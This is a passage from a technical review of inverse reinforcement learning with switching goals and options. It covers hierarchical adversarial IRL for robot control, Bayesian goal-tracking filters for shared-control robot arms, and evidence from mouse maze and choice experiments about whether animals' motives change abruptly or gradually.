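In each round, the learner acts, the rewards and the gate train together as a discriminator, and the policies then train on the combined reward. The method needs only the demonstrator's states, not its actions, so it could in principle learn from video. But the gate depends only on the current state, so OptionGAN in effect gives each region of the state space its own reward and could not reproduce the mouse's round trips either. Its rewards are also plain discriminators, which become uninformative as the learner's behaviour gets closer to the demonstrator's.

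*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) presents Hierarchical AIRL, which removes the first limitation by making the previous option part of the state and the choice of the next option part of the action. The discriminator has the AIRL form with f(s,o′,o,a). In each round, the algorithm runs the current policies, uses a network to sample options for the demonstrations, and updates that network, the discriminator and both levels of policy. The policies maximise a weighted sum of the AIRL reward and directed information. This version of directed information includes the action taken under the current option, so switches that show only in the action also count towards it.

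At a perfect match, the recovered reward is

f(s,o′,o,a) = log π_H(o|s,o′) + log π_L(a|s,o)

where π_L is the low-level policy. The first term pays the agent for switching when the demonstrator would. The agent plans its switches to maximise one overall reward, whereas in a switching reward model the change of mode happens to the demonstrator.

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal report an average return of 3,502 for their full method on the hopping robot. The average fell to 1,841 without directed information and to 2,574 with GAIL's discriminator in place of AIRL's. On the box task, the averages were 113.9, 81.6 and 80.2, in the same order. Each average comes from only three training runs. Directed-Info GAIL did worse than GAIL in their comparison, although Sharma and colleagues had found the two about equal. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse result to Directed-Info GAIL's two-stage training,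 which fixes the high-level policy before the low-level policies have finished learning.

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 extension, adds a task code that stays fixed for the whole trajectory. Training encourages high mutual information for the task code and high directed information for the options, so the method can model both fixed types and switching. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recovers a reward for each option without a discriminator. It finds rewards under which small changes to the demonstrator's sub-policies and stopping rules would bring no improvement.

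### Goals, motor phases and option counts

Sheng and colleagues call their switching model "inverse option discovery" because it searches for the rewards that generate options. But the robot experiments give little reason to expect a separate reward behind each option. The demonstrators for the hopping and walking robots were neural networks that the researchers had trained on one fixed reward for moving forward efficiently. Because the reward stayed the same, any switching that the methods find in these demonstrations is a change in movement.

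A single policy should in principle be able to copy such a demonstrator. The scores for these robots suggest that sub-policies help mainly when demonstrations are scarce:

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Hopper: single policy | Hopper: sub-policies | Walker: single policy | Walker: sub-policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 50 trajectories | 3,623 | 3,662 | 4,858 | 5,084 |
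| Henderson and colleagues, four options | 10 trajectories | 3,736 | 3,716 | 4,159 | 4,239 |
| Jing and colleagues | 1,000 steps (hopper), 5,000 (walker) | 535 | 3,700 | 2,788 | 4,837 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the programs differ and Jing and colleagues report the best average reached at any point in training. Even so, their large gains can't come from a change in what the demonstrator wanted. On the hopper, using options only in the policy already gave a score of 3,697, so almost all of the gain came from the more flexible policy.

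On the hopper, the methods find options that correspond to phases of a hop. Sharma and colleagues' codes separate jumping, mid-air and landing. With two options, OptionGAN uses one for landing and folding the foot in, and the other for the end of take-off and the motionless part of the flight. Option-GAIL used three options whenever three or more were available.

That stable count of three may not reflect the demonstrator, since the count in OptionGAN depends on a penalty for uneven use of the options. With a strong penalty, four options each handled 21–27% of the steps. With a weak one, two of the four dropped out and the others handled 62% and 38%. The boundaries between sub-policies can also depend on a penalty. In the circle task, Sharma and colleagues' encoder at first divided the demonstrations into semicircles, which they call a valid solution that does not match intuition. The encoder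 separated the two directions only after they added a penalty for switching, which plays the same role as stickiness in the Bayesian models.

A code that looks purposeful may not represent a goal. Sharma and colleagues trained an agent to reach an apple in one of four rooms. Under one code, the agent went from the top-left room to the bottom-right, and from the top-right room to the bottom-left. The code therefore means something like "go down", while the goal is the apple. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) allows for this by modelling a demonstrator who has one reward but carries out options that the observer never sees. For example, a commuter may always walk to the station the same way without caring about the station itself.

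An experiment could distinguish the two readings by blocking the demonstrator's path partway through an option. A demonstrator pursuing a goal should find another way to the same place, while one running through a fixed movement should carry on or stop. The scores in these papers measure how well the learner performs the task, so they don't show which reading is correct.

Recent robotics research aims for more meaningful options. *ELMO* (2026) criticises earlier codes for capturing motions such as "move down" instead of intentions such as "pick up the block". It trains a planner together with a decoder that takes the robot's surroundings as input, and divides trajectories into phases of varying length, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. These phases are easier to name, but one unchanging reward for moving the block could produce all of them. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer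 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the options that make a demonstrated trajectory most likely. It judges them by whether a learner can reuse them, which is a reasonable way to test skills but gives only weak evidence of the demonstrator's motives.

### Using an option's reward under changed dynamics

The basic AIRL reward may stop being useful when the surroundings change. If a mouse turns left at a fork with probability 0.9, the reward is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right. If somebody then blocks the left-hand corridor further on, the reward is still higher for turning left.

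Fu and colleagues address this by splitting f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward to keep, and h absorbs the value of being in each state. If the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and the environment meets a technical condition on how states connect, then g equals the true reward up to a constant. They also proved that a reward can be safe under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. In their experiments, AIRL matched GAIL at ordinary imitation and did much better after the dynamics changed.

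The hierarchical AIRL reward has no such guarantee because it depends on the action and both options as well as the state. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal did not test it under changed dynamics. Henderson and colleagues varied the dynamics by collecting demonstrations from robots at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times Earth's gravity and training a learner at normal gravity. Using four options raised the return from 2,775 to 3,464 on the hopper and from 1,296 to 2,219 on a running robot.

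These gains show that options help a learner use mixed demonstrations, but not that a finished reward transfers, because the rewards kept training with the policy in the new environment. Gravity was also constant within each demonstration. OptionGAN assigned much of the 0.75-gravity data to one option and much of the 1.25-gravity data to another, so its options here partly separate types of demonstration.

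*oIRL* (2020) comes closest to a direct test. It gives each option its own AIRL discriminator, with a reward that depends only on the state, and reports higher returns than earlier methods on several tasks with changed environments. Higher returns show that the rewards and options are useful together, but one option's reward could still be wrong if the others make up for it. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, drop the requirement that rewards depend only on the state. Their discriminator uses a compressed description of states and actions that holds as little information about the dynamics as possible. The method earned higher returns than other adversarial methods on four simulated robots with changed dynamics, but it learns a single reward for the whole task.

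Even if every option's reward transferred perfectly, the stopping rules might not. A heavier robot may need to push off for longer before it folds its foot in, so a rule learned on the lighter robot would end the take-off too early. The learner would have to relearn when to switch, which requires a reward for the whole task.

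## Tracking a person's changing goal in real time

Most of the methods so far learn from finished records. A powered wheelchair, a video game assistant or a robot arm that helps someone pick up a cup has to act while the person is still moving. It has to infer the person's current goal from what they have done so far, which engineers call filtering, because the later steps that the backward pass needs haven't happened yet. A wrong guess can send the arm towards the wrong object, whereas a mislabelled step in a finished record makes the analysis only a little worse.

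The problem is easier in other ways. The designer usually lists the possible goals beforehand, such as the objects on a table, and supplies a model of how people move towards each one. Each goal is then a reward mode with a known reward, so the system only has to infer which mode is current.

Let b_t(g) be the probability, after t actions, that the person is pursuing goal g. If the goal never changes, Bayes' rule gives

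b_t(g) ∝ π_g(a_t|s_t) b_{t−1}(g)

with the values scaled to add up to 1. If the goal can change between actions, the filter first spreads the old probabilities over the goals the person may have moved to:

b_t(g) ∝ π_g(a_t|s_t) Σ_h P(g|h) b_{t−1}(h)

This is the forward pass again, rescaled at every step. The fixed-goal version treats the goal as a type.

### Twenty steps towards the old goal

Suppose two goals, A and B, are equally likely at first. Every step goes towards one of them, and a person steps towards their current goal with probability 2/3. Each step therefore doubles the odds of the goal it points to. After 20 steps towards A, the fixed-goal filter puts the odds of A at 2^20, or about a million to one. If the person then turns to B, each step towards B halves those odds, so they take 20 steps to return to even.

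Now suppose the filter allows a 5% chance of a change at each step. As the person keeps heading for A, the probability of A levels off at 95.0%, because the filter always assigns some probability to a change. Three steps towards B then lower it to 82.7%, 65.9% and 47.4%, so B is already the more likely goal.

The filter that responds faster also makes more mistakes when the goal hasn't changed. A person who wants A the whole time still takes a third of their steps towards B by mistake. In the long run, the filter with a 5% chance of change will wrongly rate B as more likely at about 14% of steps. Once the person has taken 20 more steps towards A than towards B, the fixed-goal filter has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever returning to even odds.

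| Assumed chance of change per step | Probability of A after 20 steps towards it | Steps towards B before the filter favours B | Long-run share of steps with B wrongly favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 21 | 0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 6 | about 4% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 3 | about 14% |
| 20% | 81.6% | 2 | about 26% |

Better evidence helps with both problems. If each step favoured the current goal by ten to one, the 5% filter would need only two steps to change its estimate, and two mistakes in a row would have a probability of 1 in 121.

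### How people read a change of direction

People make the same kind of inference when they watch somebody else. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. They compared people's judgements with four models of a roughly rational agent. In the first, the agent has a fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change after any step. In the third, the final goal is fixed, but the agent can have a subgoal on the way. The fourth is a heuristic that uses only the latest movement, which is equivalent to a changing-goal model in which the agent picks a new goal at every step.

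The table gives the cross-validated correlation between each model and people's average judgements:

| What people judged | People | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier point on the path | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The path from a new starting point | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

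In the first experiment, the models agreed on most trials, so the heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goal model. They differed on trials where the wall had a gap. When the dot went round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest moves were consistent with both goals. The heuristic gave the two about equal ratings. If the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Only the changing-goal model fitted both judgements well. It fitted best with a 25% chance of the goal changing at each step.

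In the second experiment, people saw the whole path before judging an earlier point, so they could also use the later steps. The fixed-goal and subgoal models must give the same answer at every point on a path, so their low correlations with people's judgments are partly a result of the design. The best-fitting probability of a goal change rose to 65%. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking about earlier goals may have led people to expect changes.

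The changing-goal model fails in the third experiment. People watched up to four complete paths by the same agent, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. When the earlier paths had all made a detour through the same spot, people expected another detour. The model treated each detour as a change of mind, so it predicted further arbitrary changes. Although a single detour can look like a change of mind, repeating it from different starting points suggests that the agent planned it.

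Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable the paths were under each model. In every experiment, the model that made the paths most probable also matched people's judgments best, so people may choose between these explanations by how probable each one makes the path. But the experimenters designed the paths, so the correlations show how people interpret a change of direction, not how often they would be right about a real person.

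### Predicting a goal and sharing control

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same machine together. The person typically steers an arm with a joystick that has fewer dimensions than the arm, and the robot adds commands of its own. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, divide the robot's task into predicting what the user wants, which they base on inverse reinforcement learning, and arbitrating between the user's command and its own. The arm carries out a blend of the two:

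a = (1 − α) a_user + α a_robot

The weight α usually rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) concludes from a user study that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is. *Assistive Teleoperation*, a shorter account of this work, adds that users preferred strong help on tasks that were very hard without it, but timid help when the robot had predicted the wrong goal.

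Their predictor scores a goal by how much of a detour the path so far would be for someone heading there. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, write the score as

P(g) · exp(−[cost so far + lowest cost from here to g − lowest cost from the start to g])

Suppose A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor. A user starts in the middle, moves 5 units towards A and then turns back for B. If we measure detours by distance, the path is already a 10-unit detour for B when the user turns. Each unit back adds 2 units to the detour for A, so the goals become equally likely only when the user is back in the middle. This is the same slow recovery as in the 20-step example. A simpler rule that ignores history and picks the nearest goal does no better here, because A remains the nearest until the user passes the middle.

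Blending also leaves the user without help until one goal stands out. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead choose the robot's action by its expected remaining cost over all the goals:

Q(b,a,u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x,a,u)

Here x is the arm's position, u is the user's input and Q_g is the remaining cost if the goal is g. If two cups stand side by side, moving forward lowers the cost for both, so the robot can start before it has identified which cup the user wants. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that the uncertainty about the goal will disappear at the next step. As a result, the robot never moves just to gather information about the user's goal.

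Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new method and needed less input. Their average preference leaned towards the older blending method, at 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), but the difference from a neutral 4 was not statistically significant. One user disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

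Javdani and colleagues model the person's goal as fixed, and each trial in their study had a single target, so they did not test what happens when a person changes their mind. Helping with several goals at once should still reduce the effects of a change, at least while the old and new goals lie in the same direction.

### Allowing for a change of goal

Jain and Argall use the switching filter from the start of this section. They assume that the person changes goals with probability Δ = 0.1 at each update, and that each of the other goals is equally likely to be next. If such a filter ran ten times a second, a goal would last one second on average, which is shorter than most reaches. A value like this works better as a way to discount old evidence than as an estimate of how often people change goals.

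The robot measures its confidence as the probability of the most likely goal minus that of the second most likely goal. It gives no help when confidence is below 30%, and its share of control reaches a maximum of 70% when confidence is 90%. One version of the filter uses only the arm's distance from each goal. The other also uses a soft-optimal rule to compare the person's joystick commands with those the robot would give for each goal.

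Twelve novices steered a robot arm through four tasks. They also did one trial per task in which they changed goal partway and pressed a button to mark the moment. After a change, Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor was often wrong with high confidence. The version with joystick commands had a significantly lower log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, on these trials. When the goal stayed the same, Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor was correct slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. This is the trade-off one would expect from the 20-step example.

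The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing switches, because the better version also used joystick commands as evidence. The evidence matters too, since the filter with joystick commands did better overall than the distance-only filter with the same Δ.

Participants finished faster with either version than without help, and fastest with the version with joystick commands. But they did all the trials without help first, then those with the distance-only version, and finally those with joystick commands, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

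The same twelve people also watched 30 recorded movements of the arm, eight of which changed goal partway, and named the goal as they watched. They noticed changes quickly but made more mistakes on the recordings where the goal changed. The filter with joystick commands was correct more of the time than they were, partly because people often said they weren't sure. Jain and Argall see this hesitation as sensible, since help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help.

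### Changes of goal in studies from 2026

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, ran an experiment that required people to change goals. Twelve participants steered an arm towards one of three pieces of stationery. In some trials they kept the same target. In others, a sound signalled them to switch targets when the arm crossed an invisible line. In a third group of trials, they went back and forth between two targets.

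Across these trials, ordinary shared autonomy did not noticeably reduce disagreement between the directions of the human and robot commands compared with no assistance, and it increased disagreement when people went back and forth. Chen and colleagues say this happened because users could not tell what the robot was trying to do. Their own system makes the arm feel sluggish when the user's command departs from the robot's intended direction, and pulls the arm in the intended direction when the robot is confident. It reduced disagreement and completion times, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

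Slow inference could also explain why the ordinary system did badly. It updates its goal estimate with the fixed-goal formula, which gives no probability to a change, so it may have kept the old target for too long. A version with a switching probability would have tested this, but the study didn't include one. The prompts usefully fix the moment of each change, but they also remove the hesitation that may come before a real change of mind.

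In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed list of goals with likely goals that a large language model repeatedly proposes from a description of the scene and the user's actions so far. After the user opens an oven, for example, the model might propose putting food inside. The filter weighs these goals by how well the joystick input matches the movements each would require. If the input points away from all of them, the robot returns full control to the user.

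The filter also limits the probability of any goal to 95%. In the 20-step example, this limit alone would let a fixed-goal filter switch to B after five steps towards it, instead of 21. The limit prevents old evidence from piling up, though it doesn't model how goals change.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. Their success rates and completion times were similar to those without assistance, but they spent less time working the controls, and eleven liked it best. They complained that one rival system kept interrupting them with wrong predictions. Another often resisted their inputs even though they had told it their goal aloud, so knowing the goal is not enough if the robot moves towards it differently from the user.

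The goals in this study changed mainly because one task led to the next. The same is true of *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), which presents a controller meant to respond to changes in intent but tests it on picking up three items in a set order. Finishing an item signals a change of goal much more clearly than abandoning one halfway, so Chen and colleagues' prompted switches are the harder test.

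### When help alters the evidence

When a robot arm assists its user, the assistance changes both where the arm goes and what the user does next. Dragan and Srinivasa list this closed loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for shared control. By contrast, an observer of mice or taxis can usually assume that watching them does not change their behaviour.

A robot that is confident in the wrong goal can work against its user. Suppose the robot in the corridor uses Jain and Argall's rule for sharing control, but with a filter that assumes the goal never changes. After 20 steps towards A, the user turns to B. The robot's confidence in A stays above 90% for the next 15 steps, so it keeps 70% of the control. If both commands have the same speed, the arm continues towards A at 40% of that speed while the user pushes the other way. If the filter instead assumes a 5% chance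 that the goal changes at each step, confidence in A drops to 65%, 32% and 5% over three steps, and the robot stops pulling towards A.

Even in the bad case, a filter that uses the joystick input will eventually detect the change. A filter that uses only the arm's position may not, because the arm is getting closer to A and each update seems to support the robot's estimate. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by computing the probabilities from the user's inputs alone. Jain and Argall's distance-only filter could in principle have the same problem, although in their study it recovered from changes early enough to be useful. Fu and colleagues reduce the effect of a wrong estimate by giving the robot only a tenth of the control, so the user can always overrule it.

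Some feedback remains even when the filter uses only the user's inputs, because users react to the robot's help. Javdani and colleagues assume that they don't, but some of their participants said they had to compensate for the robot. If the robot pulls an arm to the left, a user who wants to go straight will push to the right. A filter that ignores the robot's pull may then infer that the user's goal is on the right.

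Corrections cause similar mistakes even without help. A user who overshoots a cup has to pull back, which may look like the start of a reach for something else. The risk is greatest when the control commands are the only evidence, as in *Active Intent Disambiguation* (2020). Jain and Argall smooth over such movements by averaging their observations over two seconds, and Fu and colleagues average the input over one second. But averaging also delays the response to a real change. If a user reverses a steady push on the joystick, a two-second average of the input still points in the old direction for the first second.

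Effective help from the robot can also leave the filter with too little evidence. Some of Javdani and colleagues' participants learned to let the robot do most of the work and touched the joystick only to correct it. If a filter assumes a 5% chance that the goal changes at each step and treats the absence of input as uninformative, its probabilities drift back towards equal. Starting from 95%, confidence falls below 30% after 11 steps, and under Jain and Argall's rule the robot would then stop helping a satisfied user. The designer could apply the switching probability only while the user is moving the joystick, but the robot would then continue towards the old goal when someone lets go to reconsider.

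## Evidence of switching goals in animals

Evidence that an animal has switched goals has to come from its choices or from measurements of its brain and body. The designer of a robot arm, by contrast, can list a user's goals in advance or have the user press a button when a goal changes. Much of the best-known evidence in animals concerns switches of strategy, and an animal can change its strategy without changing what it wants.

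### Strategies in a perceptual task

Hao Zhu and colleagues, in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, base their case for discrete goals partly on a 2022 analysis, led by Zoe Ashwood, of mice and people making perceptual decisions. In such tasks, the subject judges a stimulus and answers left or right, and sometimes errs even when the stimulus is easy. One explanation is that these lapses are independent slips. The 2022 analysis instead fitted a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state z has its own rule for choosing:

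P(right|x,z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_z·x))

The vector x contains the stimulus, a constant and other factors such as recent choices, and w_z contains their weights in state z. Suppose an easy stimulus on the right has a strength of 1. In a state with a weight of 3 on the stimulus and no bias, the animal chooses the right side 95% of the time. In a state with a weight of 1 on the stimulus and a leftward bias of 2, it chooses the right side 27% of the time.

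The analysis found one engaged state, in which choices depended heavily on the stimulus, and several biased states with frequent errors. The states lasted tens to hundreds of trials, and mice often switched between them several times within a session. The states were very similar across mice. A state that lasts 50 trials on average has a 98% chance of continuing from one trial to the next. Errors therefore come in runs, which would not happen if they were independent slips.

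These states are strategies rather than reward modes. A mouse could want the same drop of water in all of them and just pay less attention in some. But Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that errors on easy trials may come from a drive to explore, since the only way to explore in such a task is to give the wrong answer. In that case a biased state would involve a different goal. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

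Some of the switching also looks like adaptation to the task. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of trials in which the more common side changed from block to block. Its model has two engaged and two disengaged states, and the probabilities of moving between them depend on outside inputs. Mice used left-biased strategies more often in blocks that favoured the left, and likewise for the right. An animal with one unchanging goal would have good reason to switch strategies in this way.

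### Two groups of mice in one maze

A maze provides better evidence about goals because animals with different goals go to different places. Rosenberg and colleagues observed two groups of ten mice in their 127-node labyrinth. One group was water-deprived, while the other had free access to water in the home cage and got none from the port. The researchers excluded one mouse from the second group because it never went past the first fork.

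The two groups spent similar shares of the night in the maze (47% and 44%). Every water-deprived mouse found the water port within about half an hour, and late in the night about three quarters of their trips from the entrance to the port had no wrong turns. They started about half of their visits by going for water and the rest by exploring. The mice with free water explored for 95% of their time in the maze.

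Depriving one group of mice of water changed their behaviour, which is good evidence that thirst matters. Because this compares different animals, it doesn't show that any one mouse switches goals. The evidence for switching is within each thirsty mouse's record, where direct runs to the port alternate with long wanderings.

Exploration may not need its own reward map. Rosenberg and colleagues found that four simple biases, such as going forward instead of turning back and alternating left and right turns, differed by only about 3% between mice. A simulated mouse with only these biases searched the maze about 87% as efficiently as a real one. A model that explains exploration by rewards at particular places may therefore be describing turning habits.

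### Rewards that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assumed that a mouse's motives change gradually. Their reward at time t is a weighted sum of K "goal maps":

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s)

The goal map u_k gives a reward for every place s, and the weight α_{k,t} sets how much that map matters at time t. Each weight follows a Gaussian random walk, changing at each step by a random draw with mean zero and variance σ². In a 5×5 grid with 50 time steps, a separate reward for every place and time would need 1,250 numbers, whereas two goal maps and their weights need 150.

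The random walk allows sudden changes in the weights but makes them improbable. If a weight rises by 1 in a single step, the log-probability falls by 1/(2σ²), and spreading the rise evenly over n steps divides that fall by n. In the simulated test, σ² was 1/128, so a sudden rise of 1 lowers the log-probability by 64, while the same rise over ten steps lowers it by 6.4. The estimated weights can still change sharply if the data support it strongly enough.

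The algorithm alternates between updating the maps with the weights fixed and updating the weights with the maps fixed. Like most switching models, it leaves out anticipation. It recovered the true maps and weights on simulated data.

Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select maze trips with similar routes and timing. They kept 200 trips by water-deprived mice and 207 by other mice, recorded at one step per second, and held out a fifth of them for testing. The method can fit about 4,000 decisions in 20 minutes on a laptop. One group's ten full records contain about 150,000 one-second steps, so 4,000 decisions cover only about 3% of that group's behaviour.

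For the water-deprived mice, the method found a "water" map and a "home" map, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. Ashwood and colleagues attribute this change to satiation and fatigue, but it more likely marks the moment when a typical mouse had reached the port and turned for home. A practised mouse can reach the port in as little as two seconds, and six seconds is a short time in which to get tired.

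For the mice with free water, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewards many places in the maze but not the entrance. In both groups, the drifting rewards predicted the held-out trips far better than two methods with a fixed reward. This shows that the reward should depend on something besides location, but it doesn't show that the change is gradual, because neither fixed-reward method allowed any change.

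The model also uses the same weights for every trip, so it assigns all mice the same motives at a given time, such as six seconds after entering. Trips therefore need a similar time course, which is why the selection was necessary. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) refitted the model to the maze data but judged it unsuitable for recordings of freely moving animals, which do not consist of repeated trips of equal length.

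### Comparing steps with drift

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning instead allows goals to switch at different times on different trips. It predicted behaviour better than the drifting model in the simulated grid described earlier. There, the drifting model initially overestimated the probability that the agent had given up, then underestimated it after the eighth step.

The simulated agent switched in steps by design, so this test shows which method recovers steps better, not how animals behave. The simulations for the drifting model had the opposite bias because Ashwood and colleagues generated them from smoothly changing weights. Each method therefore did well on data that suited its assumptions.

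The maze comparison used the same selected trips for both methods, with one to four modes or maps. For the water-deprived mice, adding modes greatly improved the switching model's held-out likelihood, while adding maps helped the drifting model only a little. The Bayesian information criterion consistently favoured the switching model once there was more than one mode, and was lowest with two modes, "thirsty" and "tired". A thirsty mouse was more likely to become tired than a tired mouse was to become thirsty.

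The criterion also selected two modes for the mice with free water, "exploring" and "tired". The switching model again predicted better, but the result is harder to interpret. A mouse in the exploring mode was more likely to leave it at the next step than to stay. If each step is one second, the mode lasts less than two seconds on average, which is very brief for a group that explored for 95% of its time in the maze.

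Hao Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function may describe changes of goal better than a smooth one. The maze results favour their model, but the two models differ in several other ways.

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning and the drifting model infer rewards differently, which gave hierarchical inverse Q-learning an advantage in the simulated grid even when both had only one mode. The drifting model's rewards also depend only on location, so they cannot reproduce some policies that a separate reward for every action can.

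The timing of changes matters even more for the conclusion about abrupt switches. Suppose that after six seconds, half of the mice have turned for home and the other half are still after water. As before, a mouse moves towards its current goal with probability 0.9. A model with the same weights for every trip can't distinguish the two halves by time alone, so at a place they both pass, the best it can do is give each direction probability 0.5. Its average log-likelihood is −0.69 per move. A model given the time at which each mouse turns gets −0.33. A drifting model with separate weights for every trip could gain much of this improvement without any abrupt switches.

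Averages also cannot show whether individual animals change goals abruptly or gradually. If five mice change goals abruptly after 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 seconds, the share heading home rises gradually from zero to 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar warning about learning curves. Their average curve looked smooth, although at least five of the ten water-deprived mice suddenly began taking long direct paths to the port. The switching model allows only abrupt changes, yet the probability of being thirsty still falls gradually when averaged over 200 trips.

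### Three modes in a reversal task

Hao Zhu and colleagues also fitted their model to nine water-restricted mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout after at least 20 trials, once the mouse had chosen correctly in 75% of the last 15. The data covered 64 sessions of about 87 trials each. The researchers defined the state as the choices and outcomes of the last three trials, which gives 64 possible states, so that rewards could depend on recent events.

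Models with several modes predicted held-out choices much better than a model with one. The researchers settled on three modes:

| Mode | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | Repeats a rewarded choice and changes sides after an error |
| Disengaged | Repeats a rewarded choice but chooses at random after an error |
| Exploration | Changes sides whether or not the last choice was rewarded |

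The mice were correct on 86% of trials in the exploitation mode, 64% and 56% in the other two modes, and 74% overall. The exploration mode usually appeared at the start of a block and lasted only a few trials.

The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model assigns trials to exploitation mode when they follow the exploitation rule, and following that rule usually produces correct choices. The rewarded spout always gives water, so a mouse that follows the rule perfectly is wrong only on the first trial after a reversal. Stronger evidence is that mice that were more likely to be in exploitation mode at the end of a block were more likely to explore at the start of the next. This suggests that exploration is an attentive mouse's response rather than disengagement.

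As in the perceptual task, a mouse could want water in all three modes, because the model's unrestricted rewards can describe any strategy. The researchers also did not fit a drifting model to this task, so it provides no evidence that the changes are abrupt rather than gradual.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would change only the rule for how motives evolve. Both models should use the same trips, discount factor, form of reward, method of solving for it and procedure for choosing the number of maps. Both should also be free to place changes at different times in different trips. The researchers should choose among restarts using data kept separate from the final test, unlike in the experiments with hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

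The drifting model has a weight for every map at every time step, but the random walk keeps each map's weight similar from one step to the next. Counting every weight as a free parameter would overstate the model's flexibility, so held-out likelihood is a better way to compare the models than the information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

The researchers should also fit both models to simulated animals, some with motives that switch in steps and some with motives that drift. If the switching model fits better even when the simulated motives drift, its better fit to real mice is weak evidence that their motives change in steps.

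A short record may not be enough to distinguish a gradual change from a sudden step. Suppose a mouse's probability of going left falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.2 over 100 choices. A model with a single step halfway, from the average of the first half to the average of the second, fits almost as well. On average, the log-likelihood of the true gradual model is only 2.4 units higher, a likelihood ratio of about 11. Several such records from the same animal could separate the two models, provided the timing of the change can vary between records. A hidden Markov model fitted to any one of these records may still assign most choices to one of two modes with high posterior probability, so such high probabilities are not evidence of real steps.

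The choice of inner model may matter less for finding the modes themselves. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (2026) fitted two hidden Markov models to rats' decisions, one with the logistic rule described above and one with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a choice. (This "drift" occurs within a single decision and is unrelated to changing motives.) Both models produced similar hidden states and predicted choices about equally well. This suggests that the states aren't just a product of one choice rule, though the study did not compare them with a gradually changing alternative.

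### One mouse at a time

The maze comparison pools trips from ten mice, so a mode could reflect differences between mice instead of changes over time within each mouse. *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024) fits a switching model to each water-deprived mouse separately. Jha and Pillow, who had helped develop the drifting model, report that its estimated rewards showed discrete switches even though the model treated them as continuous.

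The new model has a reward map for each mode, and switches between modes follow a Markov chain with constant transition probabilities. One prior favours staying in the same mode, and another favours similar rewards in neighbouring places. Jha and colleagues left out the first 20 minutes of every record, when the mice were learning the maze, and used an average of 15,000 one-second steps per mouse. They tested the model on a held-out stretch of each mouse's record.

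Predictions stopped improving after about three modes. All ten mice had a water-seeking mode, so the evidence for switching doesn't depend on pooling animals with different goals. Jha and colleagues show transition probabilities for two mice, whose probability of staying in a mode ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. This implies average durations of about 11 to 50 seconds, although the prior may have lengthened them.

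Five of the mice divided their time fairly evenly among the water-seeking mode and two exploration modes, while the other five rarely used their third mode. Individual mice therefore seem to switch between modes, and there also seem to be fixed differences between mice. However, the two groups may partly depend on how the model divides exploration into maps, since Rosenberg and colleagues found very little difference between mice in how much they explored or how they turned.

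The estimated share of time spent on a goal also depends on the model. Jha and colleagues estimated that the mice were seeking water 30–40% of the time. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only direct paths as purposeful, and estimated that trips to the water port and the exit together took up 16% of maze time, rising to about 25% late in the night.

Because every mouse has its own sequence of modes, this study avoids the drifting model's problem with shared timing. However, it doesn't test whether goals change in steps or drift, because it never compares the new model with a drifting model fitted to the same individual records. Later work by Sheng and colleagues has the same gap. They compared their model on the maze data with the one from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, but both models assume discrete modes.

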